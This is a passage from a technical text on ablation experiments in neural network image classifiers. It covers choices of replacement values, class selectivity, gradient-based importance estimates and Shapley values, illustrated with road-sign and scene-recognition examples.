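From the last row, an engineer would conclude that unit A had been evidence against a limit of 50. The row above it shows why researchers average over many substituted values instead of relying on one. The mean also depends on the reference images. If these were all photographs of 50 km/h signs, A's mean might be 0.5, and fixing A at that value would change nothing on this sign. Anyone who reports a mean ablation should therefore state which images were used to compute the mean.

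Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their mean activation was significantly more damaging than setting them to zero, even though the mean is a typical value. They compared the two methods by removing more and more units from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They computed the mean separately for each position in the map. Because of this result, they used zero in all their other experiments.

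They do not explain this result, but a plausible reason is that many units with a ReLU output 0 most of the time. A unit that outputs 0 on nine images in ten and 5 on the tenth has a mean of 0.5, a value it never outputs. Setting the unit to 0 is therefore correct on nine images in ten, while setting it to the mean introduces a small error on those nine, and these errors add up over hundreds of units.

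In language models, setting a component's output to zero tends to be the harsher choice. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) attributes this to the residual connections, because every component adds its output to a common stream and later layers may depend on its usual contribution. ResNets have residual connections too, so the CIFAR-10 result may not carry over to them.

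### Confidence, loss or accuracy

Besides lowering the confidence, setting unit A to zero raises the *loss* (here the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class) from 0.22 to 0.50. Accuracy does not change, because "limit 50" still has the highest score. With a weight of 5, removing A would change the predicted class. If this happened on every 50 km/h sign in a test with equal numbers of all 454 classes, accuracy on that class would fall to zero, but accuracy over all classes would fall by at most 0.22 percentage points.

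An average over classes can also hide improvements. In the digit network of Meyes and colleagues, removing one hidden unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Removing another lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, and accuracy fell by far the most on the digit 1.

Ablation can move confidence and accuracy in opposite directions. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, removed whole blocks from an image classifier that combines convolutional, Mamba and attention layers. Removing one of the attention blocks raised the average confidence in the correct class but lowered accuracy. This can happen when confidence rises on many images that the network already classified correctly, while a few others are now narrowly misclassified.

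Researchers must also decide how to treat a unit whose removal lowers the loss. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, wanted to shrink a network by removing its least important units. Ranking units by the signed change in loss first removes those whose removal lowers the loss most, while ranking them by the absolute change first removes those whose removal affects the loss least. The absolute change preserved accuracy better, apparently because large changes in either direction made the network unstable as they accumulated.

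Li and Janson compare the ablated network's outputs with those of the intact network rather than with the correct labels. This suits an explanation, because a unit that causes a mistake is important to the output even though removing it would improve accuracy. For a safety question, the correct labels matter more. Some safety researchers combine the loss of confidence and changes in the predicted class into a single *criticality* score.

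### Twenty units for ski resorts

The best-known ablation experiment on single classes uses the Places365 VGG-16 that contains the airplane unit. Bau and colleagues set each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer to zero in turn, without retraining. They then measured the network's balanced accuracy at distinguishing each of the 365 scenes from all the others, where guessing gives 50%. Network dissection had matched the four units that mattered most for "ski resort" to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

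| Units in the last convolutional layer | Balanced accuracy, "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not reported |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy makes these effects look smaller than they are. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. By the same calculation, it recognises 28% without the four units and 7% without the twenty.

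Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 250 images. The validation set has 100 images of each scene, so ski resorts can account for at most 0.27 points of that fall, and more than half of the net loss came from other scenes. The twenty units are therefore not exclusive to ski resorts, although the losses elsewhere are small and spread over many scenes.

The last row shows that these twenty units carry most of the information for separating ski resorts from other scenes, but the reduced network may still be unusable for that purpose. A balanced accuracy of 77.7% could mean, for example, that it recognises 90% of ski resorts and mislabels about a third of all other scenes as ski resorts.

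Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy from removing them on validation images. Had they used the same images for both, noise alone could have made some units look important. Suppose that no unit mattered and each measured effect was a random error of about one percentage point. The largest of 512 such errors would typically be about three points, and the top twenty would average about two. Removing these twenty units would seem harmful on the images used for the ranking, but the effect would disappear on new images. Removing the units for ski resorts did lower accuracy on new images, so their importance is real, at least for photographs of the same kind.

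The pattern also holds beyond ski resorts. Across all 365 scenes, removing each scene's top twenty units left an average balanced accuracy of 53.0%, while keeping only those twenty lowered the full network's balanced accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. Removing the twenty together does not show how much each one contributes, which would require a method such as Shapley values.

### Is the damage caused by the replacement?

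If accuracy falls after an ablation, the network may have lost information it needed. The value that replaced the unit's output may also have disrupted the later layers. Li and Janson call these effects *deletion* and *spoofing*, and only deletion is evidence of what the unit contributed. Spoofing can make one image resemble another, as when a value from an 80 km/h sign is used while the network processes a 50 km/h sign. It can also create a combination that never occurred in training, such as ski lifts and a white slope with no response from the snow unit. Training never adjusted the later layers for such a combination, so their output may be arbitrary.

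The ablations in the ski-resort experiment mainly harmed one scene, but this is only weak evidence against spoofing, because disruption need not harm all scenes. A snow unit is probably close to zero on a kitchen image anyway, so setting it to zero hardly disturbs the network there. We would see damage concentrated on snowy scenes whether deletion or spoofing caused it.

An experiment by Bau and colleagues gives better support because it changed the input image instead of forcing units to a set value. They altered a photograph of a ski resort to make an adversarial example that the network classified as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less, and those for beds, heads and sofas responded more. Across 1,000 images altered in this way, the units that changed most were those that ablation had ranked as important for the old and new classes. Such images are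 unusual too, but the activations at least came from an image.

Some networks are trained with *dropout*, a method that sets a random share of units to zero at each step, so zeroed units are already part of their training. Morcos and colleagues trained small digit classifiers with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. These lost little training accuracy until the share of ablated units passed the rate used in training. This evidence does not cover the many convolutional layers that engineers train without dropout.

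Li and Janson instead propose to look for the least disruptive value. Their *optimal ablation* replaces the activation with the constant

$$
v^*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}_x\,L\big(f(x;\,a_k\leftarrow v),\,f(x)\big),
$$

where *L* measures how far the ablated output is from the original one. No replacement that ignores the image can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average damage of a mixture cannot be lower than that of its best member. If zero does more damage than *v*\*, the difference must come from spoofing, because both remove all the unit's information about the image.

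The choice of replacement value can make a large difference. Li and Janson tested components of GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences that it had to complete with the right name. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% of the damage that zero did, 33% of the damage that the mean did and 18% of the damage that resampling did. Most of the damage that researchers would have reported as importance in these tests was therefore an effect of the replacement value.

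Optimal ablation can also underestimate a unit's importance if the image set is too narrow. If the set contained only photographs of 50 km/h signs, the best constant for unit A would be near its usual 0.5, and substituting it would do almost no damage, even though the unit helps to tell those signs from others. The images have to include the classes that the unit separates.

Another option is to replace the unit's activation with its value on a nearly identical input that lacks only the feature in question. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to keep activations within their normal range. For a road sign, the matching input would be the same photograph with the 5 changed to an 8. This requires careful image editing, because a bad edit would introduce its own disturbance.

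Researchers can also repeat an experiment with several replacements to check whether the conclusion holds. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, under all three replacements tried, ablating the neurons selected for one kind of task hurt that task more than ablating other tasks' neurons did. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests four replacements on GPT-2 and finds its own ranking of components stable. But the baseline, plain single ablation, scored between 0.60 and 0.75 at finding backup components, depending on the replacement (0.5 is chance). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a model and repeats its main experiments with the mean. Agreement between replacements is reassuring but not conclusive, because they all disturb the network at the same place.

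Kousar and Zia measured how much damage any disturbance of the same size as the ablation would do at the same block. For each block of MambaVision, they recorded how mean ablation changed the block's output, then applied the same changes to the wrong channels. If the ablation changes three channels by −3, 1 and 0, this control might change them by 0, −3 and 1. The total size of the change is the same, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

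On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, removing one block of the smallest MambaVision lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled changes used as controls lowered it by almost the same amount, with an average difference of 0.02 points. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, real removals lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls, so the test can detect lost content where there is some. In that network's first layer, however, the shuffled change lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and the real removal by only 1.4.

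Kousar and Zia caution that switching off MambaVision's blocks does little damage, which leaves little room for a difference. As a share of the total damage, the content-dependent part was similar to that in the Swin Transformer. They also tested resampling, which should avoid unfamiliar values. It never did significantly less damage than using the mean, and it did more for seven of the twelve blocks. Two random activations differ by about √2 times as much as one differs from the mean, so resampling is the larger disturbance.

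These experiments remove whole blocks, so their figures may not apply to single filters in a ResNet. But the control is easy to adapt. An engineer who removes a filter could also apply a change of the same size to randomly chosen filters in the same layer and report both results.

### What it costs to remove every unit

Ablating each unit in turn takes one forward pass per unit and image. VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional filters, so 150 images need 150 × 4,224 = 633,600 passes, plus 150 for the intact network. At 434 images per second, the speed measured for the lighter ResNet-50, this would take 24 minutes, which is practical. At the same speed, the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet would take more than five days, and testing every pair of units on just the 150 images would take about five weeks.

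The layers before the ablated unit compute the same values as in the intact network, so a program can store their output and reuse it instead of recomputing it. For a unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, only the final pooling and the three fully connected layers have to run again.

A small image set also limits what the experiment can detect. With 150 images, one changed classification moves accuracy by 0.67 percentage points, and most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not appear. Loss and confidence can show smaller changes, but only for images of the classes included.

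Molchanov and colleagues removed each of the 4,224 feature maps from a VGG-16 trained to recognise 200 species of bird. The median map mattered less in deeper layers, but every layer contained both important and unimportant maps. A search of only one layer would have missed many of the important ones.

### Estimating the damage from gradients

They also tested a much cheaper estimate. If *L* is the loss and *a*<sub>k</sub>(*i*, *j*) the activation of unit *k* at one position, a first-order Taylor approximation predicts that setting the unit to zero will change the loss by

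$$
\Delta L_k\approx-\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k(i,j)}\,a_k(i,j).
$$

This estimate is gradient × input again, applied to a feature map instead of an image. One forward and one backward pass per image give the estimate for every unit, so 150 images need 150 forward and 150 backward passes.

The approximation assumes that the gradient stays constant as the activation falls to zero. For a single activation *a*, the neglected remainder is *a*²/2 times the second derivative of the loss at some point between 0 and *a*. Molchanov and colleagues left it out mainly because it takes a lot of computation. The road-sign example shows how much it can matter. The last row assumes a score of 15 for "limit 50", of which one unit supplies 10, with the other scores unchanged.

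| Unit set to zero | Actual rise in loss | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a weight of 2 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| A, with a weight of 5 | 1.15 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Unit that supplies 10 of 15 points | 2.65 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

In the last row, the network gives its answer a probability close to 1, so a small change in the score barely changes the loss and the gradient is close to zero. Yet removing the unit would make "limit 60" the top class. The estimate is therefore least accurate for units that very confident outputs depend on, which are the ones a safety engineer most wants to find.

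On the bird classifier, the rank correlation between estimated and measured importance averaged 0.73 within layers, ranging from 0.95 in the first to 0.54 in the eighth. Across all layers, it was only 0.14 before Molchanov and colleagues rescaled the estimates within each layer. Ranking filters by the size of their weights gave a correlation of 0.27 within layers.

A later version, from *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019), works much better. It attaches an imaginary multiplier of 1, called a gate, to each unit; setting the gate to 0 would remove the unit. It then takes the gradient with respect to the gate and squares it, so large effects in either direction count as important.

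The gate's position strongly affected the rank correlation with measured importance. For the first convolution in the blocks of a ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.955 with the gate after batch normalisation and 0.275 with the gate before it. This fits the arithmetic for zeroed weights, since closing a gate before batch normalisation leaves a constant output.

With gates after batch normalisation, the rank correlation across all layers was 0.965 for a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, compared with 0.287 for the 2016 version. Within single layers it averaged 0.870, so part of the higher figure comes from differences between layers. Molchanov and colleagues needed the estimates for pruning, which aims to find thousands of units that hardly matter, and a few misranked units do little harm. A correlation over all units could remain high even if the estimate missed several of the most important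 ones.

For a safety analysis, the estimate is more useful for choosing which units to ablate. An engineer could ablate the 200 units of VGG-16 with the highest estimates and 200 picked at random from the rest, which takes 60,000 passes on 150 images instead of 633,600. If some of the random units also turn out to be important, the estimate fails to identify others like them, and she would have to ablate more of the network.

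## Whether a selective unit is an important one

An engineer who cannot remove every unit has to choose which ones to test. A natural choice is to test selective units, such as one that responds strongly to pedestrians and hardly at all to anything else. Published results seem to conflict on whether such units matter more than others.

Morcos and colleagues measured how clear a unit's favourite is with an index adapted from neuroscience. They averaged the unit's feature map into one number per image, and then averaged these numbers over all test images of each class. If μ<sub>max</sub> is the highest class average and μ<sub>−max</sub> the mean over all other classes, the unit's *class selectivity* is

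$$
\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}} .
$$

It is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Here are two units in a classifier with four classes of road sign:

| | Limit 50 | Limit 60 | Stop | Give way | Class selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8 |
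| Unit Q | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5 |

Q separates speed limits from other signs perfectly, yet P has the higher score. P would still score 0.8 if all its activations were a hundred times smaller, because the index is a ratio. A unit that responds to many classes can also score highly. With 1,000 classes, a unit that responds equally to 100 breeds of dog and to nothing else scores 0.82.

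The index also leaves out the weights that later layers apply to the unit's output. Units A and B from the first section have identical maps and therefore identical selectivity, but only A affects the score for "limit 50". Selectivity therefore does not guarantee importance, and researchers have to test experimentally how often selective units are important.

### The argument from selectivity

People who explain a classifier through its selective units rely on an argument with three premises:

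1. Training produces units that respond much more to one class than to the others.
2. The network needs such units in order to classify well.
3. The trained network's output depends on its selective units more than on its other units.

If all three hold, knowing what the selective units respond to goes a long way towards explaining the network's decisions.

A unit's preference for one class is not by itself a sign that the network uses that preference, because some selective units exist before any training. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports units selective for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in networks with random weights. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) found that 35.7% of units in one layer of a trained AlexNet responded more to faces, bodies, scenes or written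 words than to other pictures, against 14.6% with random weights. The preferences in the untrained network were also weaker and did not carry over to a second set of pictures, so training clearly adds selectivity.

Selective units may also make up a smaller share of the neurons in very large models. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied neurons whose activations match across independently trained transformers, including vision models of up to 5 billion parameters. These shared neurons become more selective as models grow, but their number rises only as the total number of neurons raised to a power of about 0.5 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many shared ones, so their share would fall by about 60%. The study did not cover convolutional networks, so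 these figures may not apply to them.

### Selectivity and average damage

Morcos and colleagues tested whether the output depends more on selective units by setting units to zero one at a time and recording the rise in test loss. If selective units mattered more, selectivity should have a clearly positive rank correlation with that rise. The correlation was 0.095 for a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and −0.428 for an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units was also no more harmful than removing others. The results were similar when they replaced the selectivity index with mutual information, which is also high for units that carry information about many classes.

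The negative correlation between selectivity and importance may partly reflect differences between layers. When Morcos and colleagues computed it layer by layer, early layers accounted for the vast majority of it, and later layers showed no relationship. They also found that selectivity rises with depth and that ablation does more damage in early layers. These two trends alone can produce a negative correlation. Suppose two early units have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2 and cause damage of 5 and 6, while two late units have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8 and cause damage of 1 and 2. The more selective unit matters more within each layer, but the rank correlation over all four units is −0.6.

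So −0.428 is poor evidence that selectivity makes a unit less useful. The lack of any relationship in later layers, where people look for units named after objects, is harder to dismiss.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that depended more on single units tended to generalise poorly to new images. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In another 192 networks trained with varied settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Batch normalisation increased this robustness and made units less selective.

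They concluded that highly selective units might harm a network, and that methods such as feature visualisation might therefore mislead. The evidence for harm is indirect, since batch normalisation changes much else besides selectivity. They also noted that they measured selectivity only for classes, not for features such as curves or wheels.

### One unit for beds

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy on each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on the 365 scenes of Places365, one unit in the last convolutional layer responds mainly to beds. They set its weights and bias to zero, which switches a unit off in a network without batch normalisation. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". Removing a unit for waterfalls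 lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

Both results can be true because every scene has the same number of validation images, so overall accuracy is the plain average of the 365 class accuracies:

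$$
\frac{23}{365}\approx0.06,\qquad \frac{15}{365}\approx0.04 .
$$

The two bedroom scenes together account for about 0.10 points of the 0.2-point fall in the average. The rest comes from smaller losses in other classes, partly offset by some gains.

Zhou and colleagues found both patterns in the same network. Removing a more selective unit hurt overall accuracy less but hurt the worst-affected class more. This supports the claim that outputs depend on selective units, but only for a few classes. However, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) note in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that the worst-affected class in this experiment was not always the one the unit was selective for.

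### The worst of 365 classes

Choosing the class that loses the most accuracy also selects for chance losses. Removing any unit will change some borderline images from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Suppose it changes the result for 4% of images, half in each direction, and affects no class more than another. With the 200 validation images per scene that Zhou and colleagues give, an average of eight results would change in each class. The worst of 365 classes would then typically lose about 4 percentage points of accuracy, even though the unit has no special role. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and only 50 images in each, the worst class would lose about 10 points.

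Losses of 23 and 50 points are far too large for this explanation. Losses just over 10 points are less convincing, especially on ImageNet. The 4% is an invented figure, and the real one could be higher. The worst-class figure therefore needs a baseline that is equally affected by luck.

For one such baseline, Zhou and colleagues replaced a layer's units with random mixtures of them, which should have no special meaning. They then set one mixture at a time to zero and again recorded the damage to the worst-affected class. Removing real units did more damage than removing mixtures in both AlexNet and a ResNet-18. Both measurements take the maximum over all classes, so chance inflates both.

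Another check is whether a unit's responses predict which class is harmed most by ablating it, which they could not do if chance determined that class. Zhou and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the units of three AlexNets and used it to predict the worst-affected class for each unit in two others. It was right 38% of the time using class selectivity alone and 39% using the overlap with labelled concepts. Guessing evenly among the 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time, although always choosing the most often damaged class would do somewhat better.

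The cleanest remedy is to pick the classes harmed most on one set of images and measure their losses on another, as Bau and colleagues did with the units for ski resorts. Prince and colleagues did this with an AlexNet trained without class labels, to which they had added a classification layer. When they removed all face-selective units at once, the ten classes that suffered most, among them several breeds of dog, lost 53.2 points of top-5 accuracy on images not used to pick them. Removing only the scene-selective units raised accuracy on those ten classes by 2.4 points. Removing random groups of the same size caused no meaningful differences between classes. This is strong evidence that large groups of units with similar preferences matter to particular classes, but it does not show what any one unit does.

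### Later replications

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, repeated the comparison on ten ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. They removed units from one stage of the network at a time, in random order or starting with the most selective. In the early and middle stages, removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing random ones, as Morcos and colleagues would predict. In the last stage it reduced accuracy more, which is plausible because that stage feeds the class scores almost directly.

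Two other groups confirmed the result for single units, according to Leavitt and Morcos. But when one of these groups removed many units together, selectivity appeared beneficial. This could happen if several units do the same job, so that removing just one changes little.

Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation reduces the damage that ablating a unit does to the worst-affected class. Single units therefore probably have milder effects in a ResNet than in an AlexNet without batch normalisation. Dropout in the last convolutional layer reduced the damage there but increased it one layer earlier, so a search of only the last layer could miss important units.

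Other methods give similar evidence. *Linking in Style* (2024) perturbed units one at a time and found that some affected one class and a few affected several, while some classes, such as "Border Collie", were not affected by any single unit. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) studied an audio model and found that removing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected classification more than removing random neurons. Removing the 26 neurons also improved recognition of country and pop, and such gains help hide losses in other classes when results are averaged.

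### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses units it was trained with. It cannot show whether a network has to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$
\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\times\text{mean class selectivity}.
$$

With α = −1, a network whose mean selectivity is 0.35 incurs a penalty of 0.35, so training pushes selectivity down. A positive α rewards selectivity instead. The output layer is exempt because its units have to be selective for the network to classify.

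| Network and images | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| The same, α = −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| The same, α = −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from ordinary training |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower than normal | unchanged |
| The same | about 20 times lower | about 2 points lower |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5 points lower |

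Rewarding selectivity hurt accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and at α = 5 the ResNet-18 fell to about 25%.

The penalty could shift selectivity from single units into mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective mixtures and found that their selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In these layers, close to the output, the information about classes apparently remained but was no longer aligned with single units.

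These results refute the premise that a network needs selective units to classify well, at least for small networks on small images. They do not show that an ordinarily trained network makes no use of its selective units. An engineer has to explain the network in the car, and the fact that another network works without a pedestrian unit is no evidence that the car's network does too.

The two-point gain may not generalise either. Ranadive and colleagues applied the penalty with α = −1 to the early and middle stages of a ResNet-50, and it made little difference. According to their summary of a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, lower selectivity makes networks more robust to natural disturbances of the image, while higher selectivity makes them more robust to adversarial attacks.

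### Selectivity early in training

To find out why training keeps producing selective units even if networks can do without them, Ranadive and colleagues measured selectivity throughout training. In their ResNet-50s, it rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through all training images). It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the networks' early and middle stages, though not to zero, and stayed high in the last stage.

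They then applied a much stronger penalty, α = −20, to the early and middle stages. Networks penalised from the start ended with clearly lower accuracy, while those penalised from the end of the first epoch or from the fifth epoch on did almost as well as normal networks. Rewarding selectivity during the first few epochs did not help.

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units in the early and middle stages of a finished network are largely left over from the start of training, when they were useful. Their ablations partly support this. Removing selective units did more harm in early epochs than in late ones, but in these stages of the network, removing random units did even more harm throughout training. The researchers do not know why the first epoch matters so much, but they suspect that selective units serve as crude shortcuts while the network still behaves almost linearly.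 If they are right, an engineer can find a unit in the middle of a ResNet-50 that is clearly selective for one class but that the finished network hardly depends on.

### From bedrooms to pedestrians

In a perception system, overall accuracy can hide the loss that matters most. Suppose a test contains 10,000 road users and objects, including 300 pedestrians, and the network recognises 270 of the pedestrians. Removing one unit reduces that number to 180. Accuracy on pedestrians falls by 30 percentage points, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 points. If the removal also corrects 90 mistakes about parked cars, overall accuracy does not change.

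Studies should therefore at least report each class separately, and should ideally decide beforehand what result would count against the explanation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show how to make a claim about selective units precise enough for an experiment to refute. They start from the claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function, which is too vague to test. A better version is that removing such neurons lowers test accuracy. The strongest version is that accuracy will fall on the images that contain the feature, in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. They compare this with a rival prediction that removing a selective mixture of neurons does more damage. Zhou and colleagues came close to testing this, but used random mixtures rather than selective ones.

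For a supposed pedestrian unit, the engineer would predict that removing it lowers accuracy on pedestrians more than removing random units from the same layer. Naming the class in advance keeps her from selecting whichever class happened to lose the most accuracy, but if she chose the unit from hundreds, she still has to test it on images she didn't use to choose it. If the loss is no larger than for random units, she should stop citing the unit as an explanation of how the network recognises pedestrians. She still couldn't conclude that the network ignores what the unit computes, because other units may supply the same information.

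## Shared work, backup units and mixed meanings

When units share a task, removing them one at a time can give a wrong estimate of how much each one matters. For example, a network might recognise stop signs with two units. One outputs 1 for the sign's red colour and the other for its octagonal outline, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The last layer adds the two outputs and reports a stop sign if the sum reaches a threshold. Either unit is enough if the threshold is 1, but the network needs both if it is 2.

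| Units left in place | Stop signs recognised, threshold 1 | Stop signs recognised, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| Red only | 100% | 0% |
| Octagon only | 100% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

With a threshold of 1, removing either unit alone changes nothing, so single ablation gives both an importance of zero, even though the network fails when both are removed. With a threshold of 2, removing either unit loses all 100 percentage points, so single ablation gives the pair a combined importance of 200 points, although the network can lose only 100.

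The *Shapley value*, which game theorists use to divide a joint reward among players, avoids this miscounting. A unit's Shapley value is the drop in accuracy when that unit is removed, averaged over every possible order of removing the units. With a threshold of 1, removing the first unit leaves accuracy unchanged, and removing the second lowers it by 100 points. Each unit goes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 50 points. With a threshold of 2, the whole 100-point drop comes at the first removal, so each unit again gets 50.

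The values now add up to 100, but they are the same for two networks that fail in very different ways. Suppose a sign's paint has faded and the red unit stays at 0. The first network still recognises the sign and the second misses it. To tell the networks apart, an engineer needs the *interaction* between the units. If *V* is the share of signs recognised with the units in brackets left in place, this is

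$$
V(\text{red, octagon})-V(\text{red})-V(\text{octagon})+V(\text{neither}).
$$

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the first network and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the second. A negative interaction means the units back each other up, and a positive one means they depend on each other.

### Shapley values for 17,216 filters

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the idea to Inception-v3, a network with 17,216 filters trained on ImageNet. For a set *N* of *n* filters, the value of filter *i* is

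$$
\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}},
$$

where *V*(*S*) is the accuracy when only the filters in *S* work normally and all others stay fixed at their mean output. No computer could go through every subset, so the program shuffles the filters, removes them in that order and averages the losses over many shuffles. It abandons a shuffle once the network is practically dead, and it spends its remaining effort on filters that might still belong among the top 100. In a smaller network, most filters then needed fewer than 10,000 samples, compared with around 100,000 for plain sampling.

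Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. The top twenty are about 0.1% of all filters, and Ghorbani and Zou measured the damage on images they had not used to rank the filters, so the ranking does identify filters that matter together. But many of the top filters are in early layers, where fixing a filter at its mean may disturb all later layers. A size-matched control like Kousar and Zia's would show how much of the damage comes from lost information.

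They also ranked filters for single classes. Removing the top ten for "carousel" reduced accuracy on that class to 20%, while removing the ten chosen by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, reduced it only to 64%. Ranking filters by the damage caused by removing each one alone was also less effective at finding groups that a class depends on.

For a safety analysis, though, Shapley values have two drawbacks. They average a unit's effect over networks that already lack hundreds or thousands of filters, while a car runs the intact network. They also split credit among backup units. If ten units all detect pedestrians and any one suffices, each gets a tenth of the credit, and a cutoff for "important" units may exclude all ten.

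Researchers can deliberately train a network to have such backups. Ghorbani and Zou trained a small face classifier with dropout on its filters. This moved the filters' Shapley values closer to zero and made the network more robust to losing filters, but removing the thirty filters with the highest values still destroyed its performance.

### Removing pairs and groups

Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of units from the first hidden layer of their digit network, which has 20 units and so 190 possible pairs. The most damaging single removal, of unit 12, lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points. When they removed both units 12 and 19, the network misclassified more than half of all the 6s, although it had classified those same images correctly when only one of the two was missing. Removing both units 5 and 10 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, more than the combined gains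 from removing unit 5 alone (3.14) and unit 10 alone (0.45).

Meyes and colleagues interpret the larger losses as redundancy, meaning that one unit still represents a feature when the other is gone. The losses could also result from how class scores add up. Suppose "limit 50" is the right answer and leads "limit 60" by 9 to 7, and two units each add 1.5 to the higher score. Removing one unit lowers that score to 7.5, which is still enough to win, but removing both lowers it to 6, and the sign is misclassified. The pair looks redundant when we measure accuracy, but the units' effects on the score simply add, and one unit might respond to the red rim and the other to the digit 5. An engineer who wants to know whether two units compute the same thing should therefore record scores as well as accuracy.

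Removing larger groups of neurons shows how much spare capacity a layer has. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked the neurons of fully connected networks by how much their outputs reveal about the class, then removed increasing numbers of them. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, 100 of the 500 neurons in the fourth hidden layer were enough for full accuracy, but the network lost all ability to classify only after about 250 were removed. In the third hidden layer, only about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 disabled the network, while removing all the others had a negligible effect.

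This experiment also provides evidence on whether selective units matter. Across whole networks, Amjad and colleagues found little or even negative correlation between how informative a neuron was about the class and how important it was, much as Morcos and colleagues had. But within single layers of ReLU networks, removing the most informative neurons generally did more damage than removing random ones. This relationship was weak in networks with batch normalisation, which most modern image classifiers use.

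They also describe a case that no ranking of single neurons by information can handle. Suppose P and Q are each on for half of all images, independently of each other, and the class is "sign" when exactly one of them is on. Neither neuron alone gives any information about the class, but the two together determine it. Ablation reveals this dependence, because fixing P at 0 makes the network wrong whenever P should have been on, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%.

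The evidence on groups of units is rougher for convolutional networks. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) used three small networks with 64 filters in each convolutional layer. Removing a modest share of a layer at random made little difference to accuracy, so they removed half of a layer for their main results. This affected classes very unequally. In one ablation of the first layer of a network for handwritten Japanese characters, accuracy fell by 30.9 points for one class and 0.4 for another. They caution that ablating a single unit cannot show whether the unit is important or merely lies on an important path.

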